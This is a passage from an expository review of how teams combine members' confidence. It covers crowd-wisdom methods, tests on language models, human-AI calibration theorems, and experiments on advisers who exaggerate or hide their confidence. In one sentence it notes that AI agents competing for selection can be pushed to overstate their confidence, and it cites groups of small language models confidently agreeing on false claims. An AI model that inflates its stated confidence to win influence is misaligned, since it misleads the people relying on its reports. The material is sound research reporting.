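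The rule did worse with these real pairs than with the virtual ones. On questions that most people got right, it scored 83.95%, below the better member's 86.50%. Koriat re-paired the students by accuracy, as in the earlier study, but the rule did no better. He thinks the small number of questions may be the reason.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier had objected in 2014 that good arguments matter more than confidence. When they gave groups reasoning problems with demonstrable solutions, the groups tended to adopt the right answer if any member had it, even when that member was less confident than the others. Koriat accepts that arguments can override confidence in this way, but nobody can prove from memory that Lima is east of Miami, and a faulty argument for the wrong answer can be convincing. So a team has some protection against a shared error if its members can check one another's reasoning,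 but much less if they are comparing impressions or half-remembered facts.

Warning people doesn't seem to be enough. Koriat reports from research then in progress that participants couldn't pick out the misleading questions even when told there were some.

### Experts and their second opinions

Confidence is linked to popularity even among trained professionals. Litvinova and colleagues reanalyzed data from 102 radiologists who had read mammograms twice, three to nine months apart, and from 13 specialists who had read 300 X-rays of the lower spine twice. The experts typically changed their diagnosis in 21% of the mammogram cases and 13% of the spine cases. The more the experts disagreed about a case, the less confident each was and the more likely each was to change their diagnosis. This was true whether the majority's diagnosis was right or wrong, but the evidence from the spine data is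 weaker because it included few cases that most experts got wrong.

The model was less accurate at predicting what would happen when experts followed their own confidence. When an expert's two diagnoses conflicted, choosing the more confident one was more accurate than keeping the first in cases that most experts got right. The model predicted that it would be less accurate in cases that most experts got wrong, but it was about as accurate as keeping the first. Across all cases, it was clearly more accurate than choosing between the two at random. Litvinova and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the more confident diagnosis when nothing better is available, unless there is reason to think that the experts do worse than chance.

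This is reassuring about ordinary diagnostic work, but it is limited evidence about teams because the rule chose between two opinions from the same expert. All the repeated mammograms came from women without cancer, so the only possible error was a false alarm. It would be more dangerous if radiologists confidently agreed in missing a tumor, and these data can't show how well the rule would work then.

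Someone who judges the same question twice can combine their two confidence ratings by averaging them or by taking the higher one. Litvinova, Herzog and colleagues compared these methods in *How the "Wisdom of the Inner Crowd" Can Boost Accuracy*. In their simulations, averaging improved the ratings on every kind of question, while taking the higher one was better than averaging only when at least 60% of answers were right. Averaging also did better in three sets of data from real people. They recommend averaging by default because people usually can't tell whether a question is misleading.

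### The surprisingly popular answer

Even if members can't recognize that a question is misleading, their predictions about other people's answers may reveal it. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give it. Their method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one more common than people predicted.

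One of their examples is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and historic city. The minority who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they also know why others will get it wrong. Columbia, by contrast, is the capital of South Carolina, and most people say so.

The paper models these two questions with ideal respondents, who reason perfectly from their evidence. Two thirds of them say yes to Philadelphia, but 20 out of 21 would do so if it really were the capital. Respondents know both figures, but not which one applies. Their shared background knowledge gives odds of 7 to 5 that Philadelphia is the capital, and each respondent updates these odds with a private piece of evidence.

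Someone whose evidence points to yes ends up two-thirds confident. To predict how many people will say yes, this person averages the two situations:

2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7, or 86%.

Someone whose evidence points to no is five-sixths confident that Philadelphia is not the capital, and predicts

1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7, or 71%.

Since two thirds of people make the first prediction and one third make the second, the average prediction is 81%. Only 67% say yes, so "yes" is less popular than predicted and the method correctly selects "no".

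In the model, two thirds of people again say yes for Columbia. Only one sixth would say yes if Columbia were not the capital, and the starting odds are 2 to 1 against it being the capital.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction for yes | 81% | 42% |
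| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are the same for both cities, so any rule that uses only these must give both questions the same answer and get one wrong. A majority vote gives "yes" for both, while log-odds weights give "no" for both, since one "no" at 83% outweighs two "yes" votes at 67%. No formula for weighting confidence can solve this, because only the predictions differ between the two questions.

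The method works in the model because more people choose an answer when it is true than would choose it if it were false. Respondents are unsure whether it is true, so their predictions of how many people will choose it fall between those two levels. With enough respondents, the right answer is therefore always more common than predicted. Prelec said in Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that some evidence is widely known and other evidence is concentrated in small groups.

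People's actual answers to the Philadelphia question fitted this account. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. The two groups were about equally confident, so weighting their votes by confidence didn't correct the majority's answer.

### How well it works, and when it fails

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, which covered state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions judged by dermatologists, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On the items where people also gave their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22.2% fewer errors on those items than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident on average, but that difference was not statistically significant.

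Shared knowledge can mislead a vote, as it did when art professionals judged the prices of artworks. They knew that most works sell for less than $30,000, so they sensibly leaned toward a low price when they didn't recognize a piece. Each professional had about a 30% chance of correctly placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority did so only about 10% of the time, because the vote counted the same background knowledge once for each voter. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

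The method cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. In the general-knowledge study, the average prediction of how others would answer was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the questions, compared with 22% in the other studies. Respondents who have no idea how others will answer tend to guess an even split. If everyone does so, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority answer.

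The method also needs a minority with better evidence. If nobody has heard of Harrisburg, no procedure can get that answer from the group. The method works better if the people who are right realize that they are unusual. Suppose 70% of people give a wrong answer and expect 75% to agree with them, while the other 30% are right but believe that 70% share their view. The average prediction for the wrong answer is then 61.5%. Because 70% actually give that answer, more than predicted, the method selects it. This may often happen with visual illusions, because a person who happens to see the lines correctly has little reason to think that others don't.

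Small groups are also a problem because they are more often unanimous, and the method can never overturn a unanimous answer. Such an answer has 100% of the votes, and no prediction can exceed that. If two of the model's ideal respondents answered the Philadelphia question, both would wrongly say yes 44% of the time, and the method would fail in those cases. For a team of one doctor and one AI system, the method could help only when they disagree.

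Someone who wants a particular answer to win can also cheat by predicting that few people will choose it. Prelec and colleagues suggest countering this by paying people for honest answers and accurate predictions.

### Tests on language models

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, tried the surprisingly popular method on eight language models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o, now long superseded. They combined the models in 16 groups of four and compared the method with a majority vote on three tasks. The method did worse than majority vote in all 16 groups on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and in 12 groups when the models predicted whether mothers in India would listen to health messages by phone. It did better in 15 groups when the models judged which of two chatbot responses was preferable.

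The paper suggests that the surprisingly popular method did poorly because capable language models have less of the systematic bias that the method exploits in human crowds. It also proves that, under its assumptions, a majority vote gives the right answer a larger expected margin than the method does. But the main proof assumes that the models' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed, which excludes the shared mistakes that the method is meant to correct.

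Ai and colleagues also changed a central part of the method. They calculated the models' predictions of one another's answers from how often each pair had agreed across all the questions, rather than asking the models to make them. This calculation can capture that two models usually agree, but not whether one of them can predict that a particular question will mislead the others. A closer test would ask each model to predict the others' answers to each question.

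Ai and colleagues found 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four strongest models chose the same wrong option. Majority vote was right on only 17.2% of these, though selecting the questions this way guaranteed a low score. Weighting the models by accuracy, estimated from their patterns of agreement without using the right answers, raised this to 24.8%. Confidence may not help with such shared errors, since *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that groups of some small language models reach confident agreement on false claims.

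## Why calibrated members can still make a worse team

Koriat's students were confidently wrong on misleading questions, but a person can make such errors and still be calibrated overall. Someone who is right on 90% of the questions they answer with 90% confidence may still get nearly all the misleading ones wrong. If those are the questions the team disagrees on, relying on stated confidence can make the team less accurate than any of its members, even if every member is perfectly calibrated.

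### Seventy X-rays

Suppose that a doctor and an AI system examine the same 70 X-rays, and each states the probability of a fracture. Both use only two numbers, 90% and 25%. (A 25% chance of a fracture is the same as 75% confidence in "no fracture".)

| Doctor | AI system | X-rays | With a fracture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 45 | 45 |
| 90% | 25% | 5 | 0 |
| 25% | 90% | 5 | 0 |
| 25% | 25% | 15 | 5 |

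The doctor reports a 90% chance of a fracture for 50 X-rays, of which 45 show one, and a 25% chance for 20 X-rays, of which 5 do. So the doctor is perfectly calibrated and right on 45 + 15 = 60 of the 70, or 85.7%. The AI system has the same record.

When the two agree, the team gives their shared answer, which is right on 55 of 60 X-rays. They disagree on the other ten, and all three rules give "fracture" for these. The most-confident rule does so because 90% is higher than 75%, averaging because it gives a 57.5% chance of a fracture, and log-odds weighting because the weights are 2.20 for a fracture and 1.10 against. None of the ten X-rays shows a fracture, so each rule scores 55 out of 70, or 78.6%. Either member alone would have got five more right.

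When 90% confident, the doctor is right on all 45 X-rays where the AI agrees and wrong on all five where it disagrees. This is because the two miss the same five fractures but never raise a false alarm on the same X-ray, so they disagree on every false alarm and never on a missed fracture. A team that knew this would answer "no fracture" whenever the two disagreed, and would be right on 65 of the 70.

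The most-confident rule also makes the team overconfident, although neither member is. The team gives 55 answers at 90% confidence, but only 45 of them (82%) are right.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A different formula for weighting confidence would not solve the problem in general. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers every fixed rule that takes the members' probabilities p₁, …, pₙ and returns yes or no. It calls a rule reliable if the rule is at least as accurate as the least accurate member in every setting where all the members are calibrated. This is a weak requirement, since a team normally hopes to beat its best member.

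They prove that a reliable rule must essentially always follow the same member, k. Whenever all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, the rule answers yes if pₖ is above 1/2 and no if it is below. If pₖ is exactly 1/2, the rule can give either answer, but it must always give the same one. Any other rule will be less accurate than every member of the team in some setting.

The proof shows how to build such a setting. Take the most-confident rule again, with the doctor at 90% and the AI at 25%. The rule answers "fracture", which contradicts the AI. Now imagine 31 X-rays of three types:

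- Three have no fracture. The doctor reports 90% and the AI 25%.
- Twenty-seven have a fracture. They look just like the first three to the doctor, who again reports 90%, but the AI recognizes them with certainty and reports 100%.
- One has a fracture. The AI can't tell it from the first three and reports 25%, but the doctor is certain and reports 100%.

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. Of the 30 X-rays the doctor rates 90% likely to show a fracture, 27 do, and of the four the AI rates 25% likely, one does. The rule and the doctor both answer "fracture" every time and are right on 28. The AI is right on 30, because it gets the first three right and misses only one fracture.

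In this setting, the rule does worse than the AI and as well as the doctor. Swapping their roles gives another 31 X-rays, on which the rule does worse than the doctor and as well as the AI. Across all 62 X-rays, both members are still calibrated and each is right on 58 (93.5%), but the rule is right on only 56 (90.3%).

The same construction works for any rule that doesn't always follow one member, because such a rule must contradict each member at some combination of probabilities. For each member, Peng and colleagues take one such combination and create a setting where the rule's answer there is wrong. They then add cases that the member can't tell apart from these, in whatever proportion makes the member's probability correct. For the doctor's 90%, this means nine X-rays with a fracture for each one without. In each setting, the rule does worse than one member and no better than the others,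 so in an equal mixture of the settings it does worse than every member.

### When a member is certain

The theorem has an exception for probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%. A calibrated member who reports 100% is always right, so the others' reports cannot change the answer. Based on this, Peng and colleagues suggest having one member make the decisions and another step in only to correct obvious mistakes.

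High confidence short of certainty isn't enough for this, because a calibrated member's 95% answers could all be right when the others agree and mostly wrong when they don't, as with the doctor's 90% answers. A member that reports certainty must also be right every time it does so. If an AI system reports 100% but is right on 97% of those answers, its errors could all fall on the cases where it overrules the doctor.

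### Failure is possible, not typical

The theorem establishes only that a rule fails in some setting, not how often it fails in practice. The proof constructs such a setting by choosing the worst answers for the rule.

In fact, the probabilities in the 70 X-rays are also compatible with the opposite result. Suppose that all ten disputed X-rays show a fracture, along with 40 of the 45 on which both members report 90% and none of the 15 on which both report 25%. Both members are still calibrated and still right on 60 X-rays, but the three rules now score 65. There are also cases in between:

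| Fractures among the ten disputed X-rays (half from each side) | Either member alone | Most-confident rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 of 70 | 55 of 70 |
| 4 | 60 of 70 | 59 of 70 |
| 6 | 60 of 70 | 61 of 70 |
| 10 | 60 of 70 | 65 of 70 |

The most-confident rule helps if the more confident member is right in more than half of the disagreements. It usually helped on the ordinary questions in Koriat's first studies.

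The theorem also applies only to yes-or-no questions and to rules that always give the same answer for the same probabilities. A team that used the answer of a randomly chosen member each time would match the members' average accuracy, which can't be lower than the worst member's. Peng and colleagues say that the result doesn't obviously extend to questions with more than two options.

It also concerns only the number of right answers. If the team needs a probability and is judged by squared error, simple averaging is reliable. In the original 70 X-rays, the average has a mean squared error of 0.103, compared with 0.118 for either member. But the team loses five correct diagnoses when it turns the same averages into yes-or-no answers. When there is no fracture, an average of 57.5% is closer to the truth than 90%, but it is still above 50%, so the team wrongly answers yes.

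The averages aren't calibrated either, since none of the ten X-rays at 57.5% shows a fracture. This is a general problem. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) cites a 2004 proof by Hora that when two calibrated forecasters each give probabilities for all possible values of a quantity, any real mixture of their forecasts is uncalibrated. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, averaging tends to produce underconfident forecasts when the members disagree, though it can improve calibration when the members are overconfident.

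### Independent errors

Peng and colleagues identify two conditions under which the theorem's conclusion need not apply to a team. One is independence, which Condorcet's majorities and the log-odds formula rely on.

Suppose the doctor and the AI have the same individual records as before, each reporting 90% for 45 of the 50 fractures and for 5 of the 20 X-rays without one. This time, however, one member's report doesn't help predict the other's among X-rays with a fracture, or among those without. The two would then disagree on 16 or 17 of the 70 X-rays on average, and 55% of these would show a fracture. If the team followed the more confident member, it would be right 86.8% of the time, slightly better than either member alone.

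A doctor and an AI system reading the same X-ray can't count on this. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who knows how an AI's forecasts relate to their own, but not exactly how they relate to the truth. This situation is common because people can get many forecasts from an AI cheaply, but finding out whether they were right can be slow and expensive.

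If the person knew how the forecasts relate to the truth, any new information from the AI would help. Without that knowledge, they need a rule that can't make their forecasts worse on average. In Byun and Wilder's main model, where errors are normally distributed, the person starts from their own forecast and looks at how far the AI's forecast is from what they would have expected given their own. If the AI is at least somewhat informative and the two members' errors aren't positively correlated, this difference points toward the truth, so a small adjustment in that direction is guaranteed to reduce the average squared error. If the errors are positively correlated, the difference may point the wrong way. The guarantee then holds only if the AI is good enough, and the person's own forecast poor enough, to compensate. Byun and Wilder see that case as closer to automation than to complementarity.

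They then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5, since superseded, and its smaller version. The errors had a correlation of 0.96 on a set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Asking the model to argue against the obvious view lowered these to 0.50 and −0.34. Of all the prompts they tried, this was the only one that produced a negative correlation, and it did so only for the social science experiments. (Different language models also tend to share errors with one another.)

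### Data on joint errors

The other way to escape the theorem is to learn how the members err together. Their separate track records can't reveal this. In every row of the last table, the doctor's record is identical, and so is the AI's. The team has to keep the two members' probabilities together with the correct answer for each X-ray, and then look at the cases where they disagreed. The disputed X-rays would soon show which answer to choose. (Combination rules fitted to past data use records of this kind.)

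The number of possible combinations of confidence reports grows quickly with team size. Two members who each use eleven confidence levels can produce 121 combinations, but five such members can produce about 161,000, most of which the team will never see. A team with limited data has to assume that similar combinations mean similar things.

A team can sometimes learn something without knowing any correct answers. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives the example of two calibrated weather forecasters over a season divided into thirds.

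| | First third | Middle third | Last third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecaster A's chance of rain | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Forecaster B's chance of rain | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Actual share of rainy days | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The last row follows from the other two. B reports 2/3 only in the first third, so it must rain on two thirds of those days. A reports 1/3 throughout the first two thirds, so it must rain on a third of those days overall, which leaves no rain for the middle third. By the same reasoning, it rains on two thirds of the days in the last third. Someone who expects rain only in the first and last thirds is right on 78% of days, compared with 67% for someone who follows either forecaster.

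Even when members are calibrated, more than one truth usually fits their reports. Guo and colleagues therefore look for the rule with the best guaranteed result across all of these truths. They prove that this guarantee is at least as good as following the best single member. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because their rule changes with how often each combination of reports occurs, while Peng and colleagues' rules have to be the same everywhere. For the 70 X-rays, however, the rule guarantees only 60 correct answers, which the team could get by always following the doctor.

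Members can also learn from one another's reports. In *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), two parties with different information take turns stating and revising a prediction, and learn the correct answer after each case. Each party has to be accurate within every combination of its own prediction and the other's last one. The doctor's 90% would fail this test, because it is always wrong when the AI has just reported 25%. After enough cases, the doctor would learn to answer 0% in that situation, and the team would get the disputed X-rays right.

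Collina and colleagues prove that such exchanges can match the best predictor, from a given class, that uses both parties' information. Their proof assumes, roughly, that whenever the pooled information is useful, at least one party's share is useful by itself. This assumption fails if, for example, two people each see one of two coin tosses and have to predict whether the coins match. Together they have enough information to know the answer, but each alone can only say 50%, so they learn nothing by exchanging predictions.

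### Which methods preserve calibration

Even with data on both members, a team can lose some of what its members know when it combines their answers. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines this for one person and one AI model. It describes each member as sorting cases into groups. A dermatologist might sort moles into "probably harmless", "suspicious" and "almost certainly cancer", and is calibrated if the probability attached to each group matches the share of cancers in it. More expert members use finer groups. A method of combining answers preserves a member's calibration if the probabilities it produces are still correct within each of that member's groups.

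In their setting, the AI gives its full probabilities but the person gives only an answer, because people are often bad at stating their confidence. One way to combine the two is to train another model on past cases, using the AI's probabilities and the person's answers as inputs. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the best possible model of this kind preserves the AI's calibration but generally not the person's. The dermatologist may answer "cancer" both when 60% sure and when 95% sure. If the AI's output is the same in both cases, the combined probability is too, so it is too high for the moles at 60% and too low for those at 95%.

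In a simulation, the combined probabilities had no calibration error within the AI's groups. Within the person's groups, the error averaged 9 percentage points when the two members' information overlapped and 14 points when it was independent. Such a team can still be more accurate than either member. Collecting several answers from the person or calibrating the AI within the person's groups would recover some of the lost confidence.

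Gavin Kerrigan and colleagues proposed another method in 2021, which uses a table of how often the person gives each answer for each correct answer. It multiplies the AI's probability for each option by the table's entry for the person's answer when that option is correct, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. This also loses the person's calibration. It preserves the AI's if the two members' groupings are independent among cases with the same correct answer, but otherwise it can count the same evidence twice. Suppose the AI correctly reports a 70% chance of cancer, and a dermatologist who is right 80% of the time on both cancers and harmless moles looks at the same picture and agrees. The method multiplies odds of 7 to 3 by 4 to 1 and reports 90%. If the AI has already used all the evidence in the picture, the correct figure is still 70%.

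So a better calibrated AI doesn't necessarily make a better team. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-16H, a set of 28,997 classifications by 145 people who sorted images into 16 categories. They combined one person's answer for each image with the output of VGG-19, an old image classifier. They sharpened or flattened the classifier's probabilities, which changed its calibration but not which category it ranked first. The best calibrated version never produced the best team. A likely reason is that a somewhat underconfident classifier makes up for the double counting.

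They then combined an image classifier for skin lesions with simulated experts, which were also trained models. When the expert saw only the patient's age and sex and the location of the lesion, the best calibrated classifier made the best team. When the expert used the same images as the classifier, the team was most accurate with the worst calibrated version. Making the experts noisy or biased hardly changed this pattern, which held in 55 of 56 comparisons. But the evidence that independent information explains the difference comes only from simulated experts.

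A team can also delegate each case to either the person or the AI. Every answer then comes from a calibrated member, but assigning the cases is hard because the system that does it has to compare the AI's confidence with the chance that the person will be right. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the system assigns cases optimally only if it can distinguish those where the person is better from those where the AI is better. The more fine-grained the person's expertise, the more information about it the system needs, and a system with enough of that information may make the person unnecessary.

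Delegation also works poorly when the person has information that the system lacks. Imagine a group of patients with similar scans on which the AI is right 80% of the time. Their doctor is right on 95% of the patients she has known for years, who make up half the group, and on 55% of the rest. She is right 75% of the time on average, so a system that has only the scans gives every case to the AI and scores 80%. If it could tell which patients she knows, it could give her those cases and score 87.5%. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore prefer combining answers over delegating cases when the person has a lot of information that the AI lacks.

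## How confidence persuades listeners and why speakers overstate it

In a conversation, the listener, not a formula, decides how much a confident answer counts. A speaker who knows this can choose how confident to sound.

### The confidence heuristic

Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, give the example of two friends, Ava and Ben, who are choosing between two restaurants. Ava's sister has eaten at both and much preferred one, while Ben knows nothing about either. Both would most like to eat together at the better restaurant, but would rather eat together at the worse one than not meet. Ava will probably sound surer than Ben, and he does well to go along with her even if she never gives her reasons.

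Thomas and McFadyen modeled situations like this in 1995 and called the pattern the confidence heuristic. Their model assumes that speakers express confidence in proportion to the strength of their evidence, and that listeners find more confident claims more persuasive. Two people who behave this way are in effect applying the most-confident rule without stating their confidence as numbers. Thomas and McFadyen proved that this behavior reliably leads the pair to the best joint choice when both want the same outcome but have different information.

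The confidence heuristic should matter most when people can't easily pass on the evidence itself, as when they judge whether two faces look alike. It also depends on the speaker and listener having a shared interest. A used-car dealer may know far more about a car than the buyer and sound certain that it will last five years, but the buyer has good reason to discount that certainty.

Pulford and colleagues tested whether stronger evidence makes people more confident and whether that confidence persuades others. In their first experiment, 28 pairs of students tried to identify a suspect among nine photographs. Each student had a computer-made likeness of the suspect that their partner couldn't see. On most trials one likeness was good and the other poor, and the students took turns getting the good one. They talked for up to two minutes, then each wrote down an answer. Each earned 40p if both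 chose the right face, 20p if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they chose different faces.

The researchers estimated what students would have answered before the discussion from a pilot study in which other people worked alone, because students asked to answer first might have stuck to their answers. People working alone with a poor likeness picked the right face 7% of the time, but students with the same poor likeness who had talked to a better-informed partner picked it 60% of the time. The discussion slightly hurt the better-informed students, who were right 66% of the time, compared with 73% for people who worked alone with the same likenesses.

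The second experiment used an easier task, in which 41 pairs judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. One partner's version had a clear answer, and the other's was a toss-up. After talking, the pairs agreed on the right shape in 86% of trials and disagreed in 6%. Based on the pilot results, partners who never talked would both be right in 48% of trials, since the one guessing is right half the time, and would disagree in another 48%.

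### Text, speech and who answers first

For the third experiment, 39 pairs did the shape task either face to face or by instant message from separate rooms. Pulford and colleagues expected the messages to work less well, since they carry no tone of voice, gestures or facial expressions. But the pairs agreed on the right shape in 85% of trials overall, with no significant difference between the two channels. (With about 20 pairs in each, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.)

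The conversations were very short. Often one student just suggested "A" and the other agreed. Students who were messaging rarely discussed how sure they were, but the order of their suggestions carried much of the same information. The better-informed student suggested an answer first in 73% of trials.

Students who more often suggested an answer first also got their way more often. The correlation was 0.40 when they had strong evidence and 0.43 when they had weak evidence, so suggesting an answer first seems to persuade however good the speaker's evidence is. Merely speaking first, for example to ask what the partner thought, showed no such correlation. Students with more dominant and less open personalities were also more persuasive when they had weak evidence, but personality made no detectable difference when they had strong evidence.

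These experiments varied people's evidence rather than their confidence, so they can't fully separate the effects of the two. The better-informed students gave higher confidence ratings, but only after the discussion. They may have persuaded their partners partly by describing what they had seen.

In *Own and others' confidence in social information use*, Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman (2026) isolated the effect of confidence by not letting participants talk to each other. In one experiment, 203 Americans estimated how many animals a picture contained. In another, 213 predicted how each state would vote in the 2020 presidential election. Participants in both experiments rated their own confidence, saw another participant's estimate and confidence rating, and could then revise their answer. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the other's estimate, on a scale where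 0 meant no change, 0.5 meant meeting halfway and 1 meant copying it.

On average, people moved 0.37 of the way toward a peer's estimate in the first experiment and 0.30 in the second. Moving halfway, which averages the two estimates, would normally be the better policy, so they gave their peers too little weight. When they were unsure of their own estimate of the animals, a confident peer moved them 0.12 further than an unsure one, compared with 0.05 when they were sure. The election predictions showed the same pattern, with differences of 0.08 and 0.05. The average move reached halfway only in the first experiment, when the participant was unsure and the peer was confident.

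It is sensible for unsure people to rely more on a confident peer if the peer's confidence is justified. But this also gives someone who exaggerates their confidence the most influence over unsure people, and they may be the least able to notice the exaggeration.

### Partners who converge on the same confidence

Comparing two people's confidence works only if they express it the same way. Suppose two partners make independent errors, and each has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 60% chance on the other half. If both report these chances and the pair follows whoever is more confident, tossing a coin for ties, the pair is right 82.5% of the time. But if one partner always sounds surer, that person decides every question and the pair is right only 75% of the time, no better than either partner alone.

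Pairs tend to reduce such differences through confidence matching, in which the partners' confidence levels become more alike as they work together. In a 2017 study by Dan Bang and colleagues, each participant gave an answer and a confidence rating, the computer showed both to the partner, and the more confident answer became the pair's decision. The partners' ratings became more similar than those of people working alone, especially when the pairs got feedback on their results.

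*How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bang's pairs benefited most from matching their confidence when they had similar ability. Matching can do harm if one partner is much better than the other. Suppose one partner is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and each states a confidence equal to their accuracy. If they follow the more confident partner, the pair is right 90% of the time. If both instead state 75% confidence, they can't tell from their confidence whom to follow, and tossing a coin when they disagree makes the pair right only 75% of the time.

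Blanchard and colleagues cite earlier work in which the less confident partner's confidence typically rose by more than the more confident partner's fell. This kind of confidence matching raises a pair's average confidence, whether or not its answers have improved.

In their own experiment, they studied confidence matching within a single question by having 105 pairs answer general-knowledge questions alone and then together. In one version, partners saw each other's answers and confidence ratings on a screen before answering again. In another, they talked and agreed on a joint answer. The partners' confidence quickly converged in both versions, but convergence predicted better accuracy only when they couldn't talk. Talking led to the most accurate answers overall, and matching didn't explain the gain. The gain likely came from partners being able to ask each other why they were so sure.

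The benefit of talking also depended on the partners' usual confidence, measured on other tests. When at least one partner was habitually confident, the pair gained more accuracy from talking than from seeing each other's ratings. Pairs of habitually unconfident people gained about equally from both. The researchers adjusted for cognitive ability, so this difference doesn't simply reflect more able people being more confident.

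### Whether feedback exposes overconfident advisers

Listeners can hold overconfidence against an adviser if they find out whether the adviser was right. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues studied this with witnesses whose reliability later became known. Pulford and colleagues summarize that research as showing that people first give a confident speaker the benefit of the doubt, then revise their opinion if feedback shows the confidence was unjustified.

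Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, similarly found that accurate advisers benefited from showing confidence, while confident but inaccurate ones received low credibility. But when feedback was unavailable or costly, people relied on confidence again. Teams that learn the right answers late or not at all are usually in this situation.

Even with free and immediate feedback, listeners need time to learn whether an adviser's confidence is justified. An adviser who always claims 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least eight of the first ten answers right, which would look consistent with the claim. An adviser whose 90% claim is accurate has a 7% chance of getting seven or fewer right. Listeners who judge advisers on ten answers will therefore often trust an overconfident adviser and occasionally dismiss an accurate one.

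### Advisers who compete for a client

Advisers who want influence for themselves have less reason to report their confidence honestly. Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, using a game in which a client tries to find a coin hidden in either a black urn or a white one. Two advisers see a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The proportion of black squares is the probability that the coin is in the black urn. Each adviser then names an urn and states a confidence level from 1 to 5. The client, who can't see the grid, chooses which adviser to follow before hearing the advice, based on how the two have done so far. Since the grid determines how confident an adviser should be, the researchers could measure exaggeration directly.

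Two theories make opposite predictions about how an adviser's standing affects the confidence they express. In a model by the statisticians Bayarri and DeGroot, an adviser whom the client ignores should exaggerate, because the adviser has little influence to lose and a bold correct answer may win the client over. An adviser whom the client already follows should be cautious, because a bold mistake could end the relationship. Social rank theory predicts that people of low standing will sound timid and people of high standing bold.

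About 120 people played an adviser, while a computer controlled the client and a rival adviser. They generally exaggerated their confidence, and did so more when the client was ignoring them, as Bayarri and DeGroot's model predicts. The general tendency to exaggerate was much larger (1.56 standard deviations) than the difference between being ignored and being chosen (0.28). Advisers exaggerated most when they had been doing better than their rival and the client still ignored them.

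About a third of the advisers, however, showed the opposite pattern and were more confident when the client chose them. People who were more afraid of others' disapproval were more likely to do this, though the correlation was only 0.25. Confidence again peaked among ignored but successful advisers when the researchers ran the game with 16 groups of three people, who played both advisers and the client.

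A simple scoring rule also encourages exaggeration. To model how advisers compare themselves with their rivals, Hertz and colleagues multiplied each stated confidence level by +1 if the advice was right and −1 if it was wrong. An adviser who thinks their advice has a 60% chance of being right expects to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points for each level of confidence claimed. Claiming level 5 therefore has a higher expected score than claiming level 1, although the honest answer is close to 1. AI agents that compete for selection can face a similar incentive.

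Money wasn't the only motive for exaggerating confidence. The online participants earned a bonus each time the client chose them, but those in the laboratory and the brain scanner exaggerated too, even though their payment was fixed. In a follow-up, *Self-competence increases the willingness to pay for social influence*, Hertz, Tyropoulou and colleagues (2020) let advisers give up some of their earnings to improve their chances of being chosen next time. Being chosen earned them nothing, yet 39 of 49 people online and 38 of 49 in a laboratory paid at least once. They were most likely to pay after the client had ignored their good advice. When payment only let them see whom the client had chosen, most people never paid, which suggests that those who paid to improve their chances wanted influence and weren't just using an option because it was there.

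### Misleading a partner by holding back

Speakers sometimes benefit from sounding less confident. Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013) had people state how well they thought they had done on an IQ test and then decide whether to enter a contest that the higher scorer would win. Men overstated their confidence when they benefited from deterring an opponent, while both men and women understated theirs when they benefited from the opponent entering.

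Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025), in *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, looked for both kinds of misrepresentation in the shape task from the 2018 experiments. They recruited 55 pairs of strangers and changed the payoffs so that the partners' interests conflicted. Each player got 30 points if both wrote down the right shape and 20 if both wrote down the wrong one. If only one was right, that player got 60 and the other got 0 or 10. Each point was worth £1, but only two players, drawn by lot, were paid, each for one decision. A better-informed player could therefore double the payoff by being right while the partner was wrong.

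The partners talked face to face and then wrote their answers privately. The researchers left out one pair that had agreed to give different answers every time. In the remaining 1,296 trials, the better-informed players mostly did one of four things:

| What the better-informed player did | Share of trials | Partner's written answer right | Better-informed player's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
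| Suggested the right answer first | 63% | 80% | 36.0 |
| Let the partner suggest first, then gave the right answer | 26% | 78% | 36.7 |
| Let the partner suggest first, then gave the wrong answer | 3% | 26% | 52.1 |
| Suggested the wrong answer first and stuck to it | 4% | 19% | 54.2 |

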